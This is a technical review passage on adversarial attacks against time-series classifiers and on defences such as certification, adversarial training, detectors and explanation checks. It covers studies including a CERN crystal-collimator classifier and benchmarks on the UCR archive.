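The CERN experiment in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* bases its perturbation limit on the physical sensors. At the Large Hadron Collider, bent crystals steer stray particles from the beam into an absorber. An operator rotates a crystal while two monitors, one near the crystal and one at the absorber, record particle losses. At the correct angle, called channeling, losses usually fall at the crystal and peak sharply at the absorber. A convolutional network labels each window of this two-channel signal as "channeling", "partial well" (a weaker effect at the wrong angle) or "no channeling". Experts labelled 1,689 examples, and the network correctly classified 93.9 per cent of the 296 in the test set.

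Fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors together, while electronic noise affects each separately. The permitted change at time $t$ in channel $c$ is therefore

$$\delta_{t,c} = s_c\,(0.10\,u_t + 0.02\,v_{t,c}),$$

where $s_c$ is the channel's standard deviation and $u$ and $v$ lie between −1 and 1. Each channel can move by up to 0.12 standard deviations, but the two changes can differ by at most 0.04. With a separate limit of 0.12 on each channel, they could differ by 0.24. The experimenters chose these values as a cautious upper limit on the noise in ordinary recordings.

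The attack also has to go through the network's preprocessing, which z-normalises each window and fills short windows with zeros. Suppose a normalised window is (1, −1) and an attacker changes it to (1.1, −1). Its mean is 0.05 instead of 0, so no raw recording could produce it, and normalising it again gives (1, −1), which removes the attack. A simple attack that ignored normalisation and padding seemed to leave only 9.5 per cent of windows robust. When the experimenters put the altered windows through the real preprocessing and checked them against the limits, the figure rose to 76.7 per cent.

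The table shows the results of PGD when it respected the preprocessing. The first row gives ordinary accuracy, and the other rows give the percentage of windows for which PGD found no adversarial example. The last column is for the same network after further training on adversarial examples.

| Shared and separate limits | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.9 | 94.3 |
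| 0.05 and 0.01 | 87.2 | 91.9 |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 79.4 | 86.2 |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 39.2 | 57.8 |

At the realistic limit, the attack as implemented in the software library Foolbox left the classification of 235 of the 296 windows unchanged. The same attack with the same settings in a second library, ART, left 248 unchanged. At least 13 windows that looked robust when tested with ART therefore had adversarial examples that Foolbox found.

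### The running sequence

The single perturbation from the first section, which changed a stretch of labels on one trace from "channeling" to "partial well", stayed within the same realistic limits. An operator who saw the changed labels might miss the right angle and have to repeat the scan.

The paper calls such a run of misclassified windows an adversarial sequence and examines when one has to end. Once an attacker has fixed the perturbation of all earlier readings, only the newest reading in each channel is still free. To prove that the sequence can't continue, one must show that no permitted pair of new readings gives a wrong label. With only two free numbers, this should be much easier than certifying a whole window. Testing a fine grid of values could prove it, given a limit on how fast the network's output can change between grid points.

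The study outlines proofs of two propositions. The first is that near any normalised window there are inputs that no raw recording can produce. The second is that it is impossible to extend a sequence if and only if the next window is robust to changes in its newest reading. Neither establishes how robust this network is. The percentages in the table and the attack on the sequence are test results rather than proofs. At the realistic limit, 61 windows are known to be vulnerable, but the other 235 have not been proved robust. The experimenters did not attempt formal verification, partly because z-normalisation divides by a standard deviation that depends on the perturbation, which many verification tools can't handle without special extensions.

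### What a certificate adds after a failed attack

For one of those 235 windows, a certificate at the realistic limit would prove that no permitted perturbation changes the classification, including perturbations from attacks not yet invented. If the certificate covered only a smaller limit, an adversarial example might still exist between the two limits. The absence of a certificate would not prove that the window is vulnerable, because a conservative method can fail to certify a robust input.

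The gap can be large. Smoothing needs only labels, so it could be applied to 1-NN DTW on Trace, where two attacks found no adversarial example with their usual target class. A Trace series has 275 steps, so a change of 0.1 at every step has an L2 norm of 1.66. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 90 per cent of the noisy copies get the same label, the standard formula certifies an L2 norm of 0.64, which covers a change of only 0.039 at every step. Covering 0.1 would require 99.95 per cent agreement. At 95 per cent confidence, 5,000 copies would fall just short of showing this even if they all agreed, and about 6,600 would be needed.

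The certificate would also apply only to the smoothed classifier, not the original 1-NN DTW, so anyone relying on it would have to use the majority vote. That vote may be less accurate, because noise of this size can hide the features that distinguish the classes. Since the limit is on Euclidean distance, the certificate might not cover a harmless delay of a few time steps.

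## Training, detection and model choice as defences

Most defences for time-series classifiers have no proof of robustness. Researchers retrain the classifier, check for altered inputs or switch to another network, then measure how often known attacks still succeed.

### A minimisation over a maximisation

Ordinary training looks for the network weights $\theta$ with the lowest loss on the training series. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest loss after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

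$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the trainer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so trainers use an attack as an approximation:

1. Take a batch of training series and attack them using the network's current weights.
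2. Compute the loss on the altered series with their correct labels, usually together with the loss on the originals.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, and return to step 1 with the next batch.

Adversarial training has to rerun the attack for every batch because the perturbations that fool the network change with its weights. A weak attack underestimates the maximum loss that a perturbation can cause, and the network may then learn to resist only that attack. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* points out that adversarial training is also slow and, unlike a certificate, does not guarantee robustness.

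Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on unmodified series. Suppose each of 100 time steps has a mean of +0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of these steps identifies the class 99.4 per cent of the time, but an attacker who can move each value by 0.1 can reverse the means and reduce accuracy to 0.6 per cent. Suppose one further step has the value +1 or −1 and indicates the right class in 90 per cent of series. A classifier that uses only this step is right 90 per cent of the time with or without the attack, so it is more robust but 9.4 percentage points less accurate on unmodified series.

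### Training on FGSM examples

In *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series* (2020), Rathore, Basak and colleagues attacked the ResNets that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had trained on the UCR archive. They used the 54 datasets with more than two classes and kept the budget at 0.1 throughout.

The targeted attacks tried every wrong label for every test series. Averaged over the datasets, FGSM reached the chosen label in 24 per cent of attempts and BIM in 56 per cent. The universal attack built one perturbation per dataset. It went through the training series, added the smallest step along the gradient that changed the label, then clipped the total. It skipped any series whose label FGSM couldn't change.

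For the defence, they used the original network to compute one FGSM example for each training series. They then trained that network for another 1,500 epochs on both the original series and the stored examples. This greatly simplifies the inner maximisation, because the perturbations take one step and never adapt to the changing weights. The table shows accuracies in per cent, and its first row is the mean over all 54 datasets.

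| Dataset | Original, no attack | Original, universal | Original, FGSM | Original, BIM | Retrained, FGSM | Retrained, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 54 | 80.2 | 42.7 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 70.8 | 55.6 |
| ECG5000 | 93.5 | 87.5 | 73.2 | 32.0 | 92.1 | 88.0 |
| Trace | 100.0 | 34.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| DiatomSizeReduction | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.1 | 3.9 | 92.2 | 89.9 |
| FaceFour | 95.5 | 95.5 | 70.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
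| Meat | 98.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 6.7 |

Training on FGSM examples also protected the network against BIM on ECG5000. On Meat, the retrained network withstood FGSM completely, but BIM still fooled it on more than 90 per cent of the series. Rathore and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the training protects against both attacks.

Even the favourable figures may overstate the protection. Rathore and colleagues say they used the original network to make the adversarial examples in all these experiments. If so, the last two columns show whether old perturbations transfer to the new weights, not what an attacker could do with the retrained network's own gradients. Any change of network gives some protection of this kind, since BIM's perturbations for ResNet also did less damage to the undefended FCN.

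The retrained networks' accuracy on unmodified series was not reported, so we don't know how much the defence reduces it. The results on FaceFour suggest that the reduction can be large. The retrained network scored 54.5 per cent under both attacks, less than the original network scored under FGSM. If the attacks had caused these errors, the two scores would probably differ, so the retraining itself may have caused them.

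On DiatomSizeReduction, by contrast, the retrained network was about three times as accurate under attack as the original was without an attack. The original had learned this dataset badly, and the extra training seems to have corrected this ordinary failure. Rathore and colleagues also moved each series away from its true label, whereas Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had moved it away from its predicted label. With the true label, BIM lowered the original network's accuracy to 3.9 per cent.

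On Trace, the universal perturbation lowered accuracy more than BIM did, although both had the same budget and BIM could adapt to each series. At least 18 of the 100 test series therefore had an adversarial example that BIM missed. The universal attack lowered accuracy on 45 of the 54 datasets and left it unchanged on seven. The perturbation may have stayed at zero on those seven, which would happen if FGSM had failed on every training series.

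### Later results on 128 datasets

Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, ran a fuller test with InceptionTime on all 128 UCR datasets, comparing adversarial training on PGD examples with two defences that need less computation. The first, defensive distillation, trains a network to copy the softened class probabilities of another, here with a temperature of 10. The second, Han's own method, averages the outputs of six networks. Five randomly alter each input before classifying it, for example by adding noise, smoothing the series or setting values to zero, and the sixth leaves it unchanged.

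The next table gives mean accuracies in per cent, with all changes limited to 0.1. GM is Pialla and colleagues' gradient method, C&W is Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, and SWAP raises the second-ranked class just above the first.

| Test | No defence | PGD training | Distillation | Six networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.3 | 80.7 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| FGSM | 48.6 | 57.9 | 48.0 | 62.9 |
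| BIM | 45.3 | 57.7 | 48.3 | 54.3 |
| PGD | 43.7 | 53.8 | 45.7 | 55.9 |
| GM | 47.8 | 55.6 | 57.9 | 56.1 |
| C&W | 44.6 | 52.0 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
| SWAP | 46.3 | 50.9 | 58.0 | 58.1 |
| Training time, relative | 1 | 22 | 3 | 6.5 |

PGD training lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.6 points. It raised accuracy under PGD by 10.1 points, but by only 4.6 under SWAP, an attack not used in the training. Each PGD example took 40 iterations, so based on the number of gradient computations, training should have taken about 42 times as long as the original. Han measured 22 times as long in this experiment and 38 times as long on a smaller set of datasets with another network, ResNet18.

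The measured benefit of distillation depended on the attack. Distillation worked better than PGD training against SWAP but gave almost no protection against PGD. The benefit also depended on the network. With ResNet18, distillation lowered accuracy under C&W from 48.9 to 45.6 per cent.

Han's six networks were the most accurate without an attack and did best in four of the six attacks. Han attributes the robustness to the attacker computing a gradient under one random alteration while the network classifies the series under another. An attacker who knows this can average the gradient over many alterations. If each alteration sets half the values to zero, a single gradient contains no information about half the time steps. After 20 alterations, the probability that a given step has been zero every time is about one in a million. The iterative attacks may have done some of this averaging anyway,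 since they ran for 1,000 iterations, but Han describes no attack designed to do it.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, further training of the finished particle-accelerator classifier on PGD examples improved its robustness and slightly raised its ordinary accuracy. The paper attributes the accuracy gain to the extra variety in a sparse training set. It also reports that this approach worked better than adversarial training from scratch, but gives no figures for the comparison.

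### Detecting an attack in a recurrence plot

A detector leaves the classifier alone and tries to recognise altered inputs. At the EUSIPCO signal-processing conference in 2023, Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, proposed looking for them in a recurrence plot. This is a square image in which the pixel at $(t, u)$ shows how far apart the series is at two moments:

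$$R(t,u) = |x_t - x_u| .$$

For the series (0, 3, 1, 0), the plot is as follows.

| | $u=1$ | $u=2$ | $u=3$ | $u=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t=1$ | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| $t=2$ | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| $t=3$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $t=4$ | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The diagonal is always zero. The zeros in the corners show that the series returns at step 4 to its value at step 1. Raising the third value by 0.1 changes six of the sixteen pixels, so a small perturbation leaves many traces in the image. The detector works in five steps:

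1. Compute the recurrence plot.
2. Make two more versions of it with standard image operations. Opening removes small bright specks, and closing fills small dark ones.
3. Adjust each pixel in the three images for the average brightness and contrast around it.
4. Describe the distribution of pixel values in each image by two numbers, which gives six numbers per series.
5. Compare these with the six numbers of ordinary series, using a one-class support vector machine. This method learns a boundary around normal examples and flags whatever falls outside.

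Morphological opening and closing should change the specks caused by a perturbation more than they change the signal. The detector trains only on unmodified series, so it needs no examples of attacks.

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar tested their detector on all 85 datasets of the 2015 UCR archive against four attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.1: FGSM, BIM, PGD and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which carries part of each step over into the next. The detector ranked significantly above random guessing and above an earlier detector based on measures of complexity and chaos, which failed to produce usable numbers on 13 datasets. It also computed its features 3.65 times faster on average than the earlier detector, but it was slower on the longest series, with 2,709 steps, because the plot then has more than seven million pixels.

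The detection results are given only as ranks, so they don't show what share of attacks the detector caught. False alarms could be frequent, because the support vector machine was set to treat about a tenth of its training series as outliers. If the same share held in use, the detector would flag about one genuine recording in ten.

A smaller experiment on two datasets tested random noise as strong as the adversarial perturbations. On a two-dimensional map of the six numbers, the noisy series lay apart from both the original and the attacked ones. This is encouraging because a detector that confused attacks with sensor noise would be of little use.

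Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar tested the detector against an attacker who didn't know about it, and left attackers who do to future work. An attacker who knew about the detector could exploit a weakness in the formula. Adding the same amount to every value leaves all differences, and therefore the plot, unchanged. A constant shift may not fool the classifier, but perturbations that vary slowly would barely change pixels near the diagonal.

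### Detecting the attack and choosing a network

Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025), in *ReLATE+*, combined a detector with a choice of classifier. They first trained 14 kinds of neural network on six UEA datasets and recorded how well each withstood seven attacks. When a new dataset arrives, their system proceeds as follows:

1. Look for unusual frequencies in each series with a Fourier transform, which describes the series as a whole, and a wavelet transform, which also locates short disturbances. Use whichever transform flags the larger share of series.
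2. Treat the dataset as clean if this share is below 13 per cent, as fully attacked if it is above 87 per cent, and otherwise as partly attacked.
3. If there was an attack, classify it as either a gradient attack such as FGSM or BIM, or one that searches for a small change by optimisation or by following the class boundary.
4. Find the most similar dataset on record under that type of attack. Train the three networks that did best there on the new data, and keep the best.

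With a budget of 0.1 for the gradient attacks, the system recognised 40 of 42 fully attacked datasets and classified the other two as partly attacked. Both involved DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the class boundary. The system also raised a false alarm on one of the six clean datasets, BasicMotions. There the Fourier transform flagged every clean series and none of those altered by BIM.

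Smaller perturbations were much harder to detect. When the budget fell to 0.01, the Fourier transform flagged only 54 to 58 per cent of the series altered by gradient attacks, and the wavelet transform 43 to 45 per cent. The system correctly identified the type of attack 88.7 per cent of the time. Always answering "gradient attack" would be right about 57 per cent of the time, because four of the seven attacks are of that type.

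On clean data, the networks the system chose had a mean accuracy of 93.5 per cent, compared with 95.0 per cent for the best of the 14 networks on each dataset and 81.0 per cent for a random choice. On fully attacked data, attacks succeeded only 1.9 percentage points more often against the chosen network than against the most resilient of the 14. But even the most resilient network can be weak. On UWaveGestureLibrary, attacks succeeded 42.9 per cent of the time against the chosen network.

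Kocal and colleagues report a saving in computation of 77.68 per cent compared with training and attacking all 14 networks, but their separate figures for clean, fully attacked and partly attacked data (81.07, 73.21 and 75.73 per cent) average 76.67 per cent. Most of the saving comes from training three networks instead of 14, which alone would save 79 per cent.

In step 2, the system assesses the dataset as a whole, so it can miss attacks on only a few recordings. Altering one recording in 100 raises the share of flagged series by at most one percentage point, so the dataset will usually still pass as clean. Kocal and colleagues tested partly attacked data, but they altered at least a fifth of it and used attacks that did not take the detector into account.

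### Do explanations expose tampering?

Some systems show which parts of a series led to a prediction. A cardiologist might distrust an "abnormal" label if the explanation pointed to a stretch of the recording where nothing happens. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* tests this safeguard with an attack called TSEF, which has access to the classifier and the program that explains its predictions. TSEF tries to make the classifier give a chosen wrong label while keeping the explanation on a chosen part of the series, such as the part that justified the correct label.

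The table shows results for a transformer classifier and an explanation program called TimeX++. PGD tries only to change the label, and the random baseline perturbs the series without using gradients. The explanation score measures how well the highlighted time steps match the reference, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Dataset | Success, TSEF (per cent) | Success, PGD | Success, random | Explanation score, TSEF | Explanation score, PGD | Explanation score, random |
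|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar (synthetic) | 84.8 | 84.6 | 1.4 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| SeqComb-UV (synthetic) | 56.8 | 50.2 | 2.7 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| SeqComb-MV (synthetic) | 78.9 | 74.5 | 9.0 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| ECG (heartbeats) | 95.1 | 94.6 | 9.3 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

TSEF changed labels about as often as PGD or more often, and its explanations matched the reference better. On LowVar, someone checking the explanations might have noticed PGD but not TSEF. On the other three datasets, an auditor would have had little to notice even with PGD, which made no attempt to protect the explanation but left it about as close to the reference as random noise did.

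The budget was generous, allowing each value to change by up to a tenth of the series' range. For a z-normalised heartbeat that runs from −1 to 4, that is 0.5 at every step. TSEF was much less successful on Epilepsy, a dataset of brain signals, where it reached the chosen label 19.9 per cent of the time. PGD's rate there was 19.1 per cent, so the need to preserve the explanation was not the reason for TSEF's low success rate. The study includes no random baseline for this dataset and no human evaluation of the explanations.

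### Pretrained models as targets

Pretrained models learn general features from many time series before being adapted to a particular classification task. *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification* (2026) describes two such models with public weights, MOMENT and Mantis. MOMENT learns by filling in hidden stretches of a series. Mantis learns to give similar outputs for two randomly altered copies of the same series and different outputs for different series.

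*A Survey on Time-Series Pre-Trained Models* (2023) suggested that pre-trained models might resist attacks better, because training without labels had made other deep networks more robust. Mantis, one such model, is trained to be insensitive to random changes. But a fixed adversarial template defeated brain-computer spellers that random noise barely affected, so such insensitivity may offer little protection.

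Public weights also help an attacker. Suppose a hospital keeps its final classification layer private but uses a public model unchanged for everything before it. An attacker can download the public part, compute its gradients and look for a perturbation that moves that part's output as far as possible from the original. The attacker needs no student network for the public part, though the perturbation isn't guaranteed to cause a wrong label. To measure such a classifier's robustness, an experimenter would have to attack the public part alone and the complete classifier, and compare both results with those for a network of the same design trained from scratch.

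### Attackers who know the defence

The next table shows which of these defences were tested against an attacker who took them into account. Han describes his six attacks as white-box, so the attacks presumably used the defended networks' own gradients.

| Defence | Faced an attacker who knew of it | Faced a generator network |
|---|---|---|
| Training on stored FGSM examples | Apparently not | No |
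| Training on PGD examples, UCR archive | Yes | No |
| Further training on PGD examples, particle accelerator | Yes | No |
| Distillation | Only general white-box attacks | No |
| Six networks with random alterations | Only general white-box attacks | No |
| Recurrence plots | No | No |
| ReLATE+ | No | No |
| Checking explanations | Yes | No |

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of the perturbations that an ordinary attack produces. An attacker who doesn't know about it escapes 5 per cent of the time. One who has a copy can generate 20 different perturbations for the same series, test each in private and send one that passes. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping, at least one would do so with probability

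$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64 .$$

The chances are unlikely to be independent, since an attack tends to leave similar traces each time. An attacker can also avoid detection more effectively by including the detector's output in the attack's objective, as Sokerin and colleagues did with their discriminator. The 95 per cent would then apply only to attackers who weren't trying to avoid the detector.

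The same reasoning applies to a retrained classifier. For example, a network trained on the smooth perturbations of Pialla and colleagues may remain vulnerable to jagged ones.

Generator networks could be easier or harder to stop than the attacks in these tests. GENADA's single-step attack moves every value by the full budget, which may leave a regular trace that a detector could learn. But its designers could add the detector to the generator's training loss, much as Xiao and colleagues did with a discriminator for images. A fair test would therefore retrain the generator after the defence is in place. If a generator trained on the old classifier fails against the retrained classifier, this shows only that its perturbations don't transfer.
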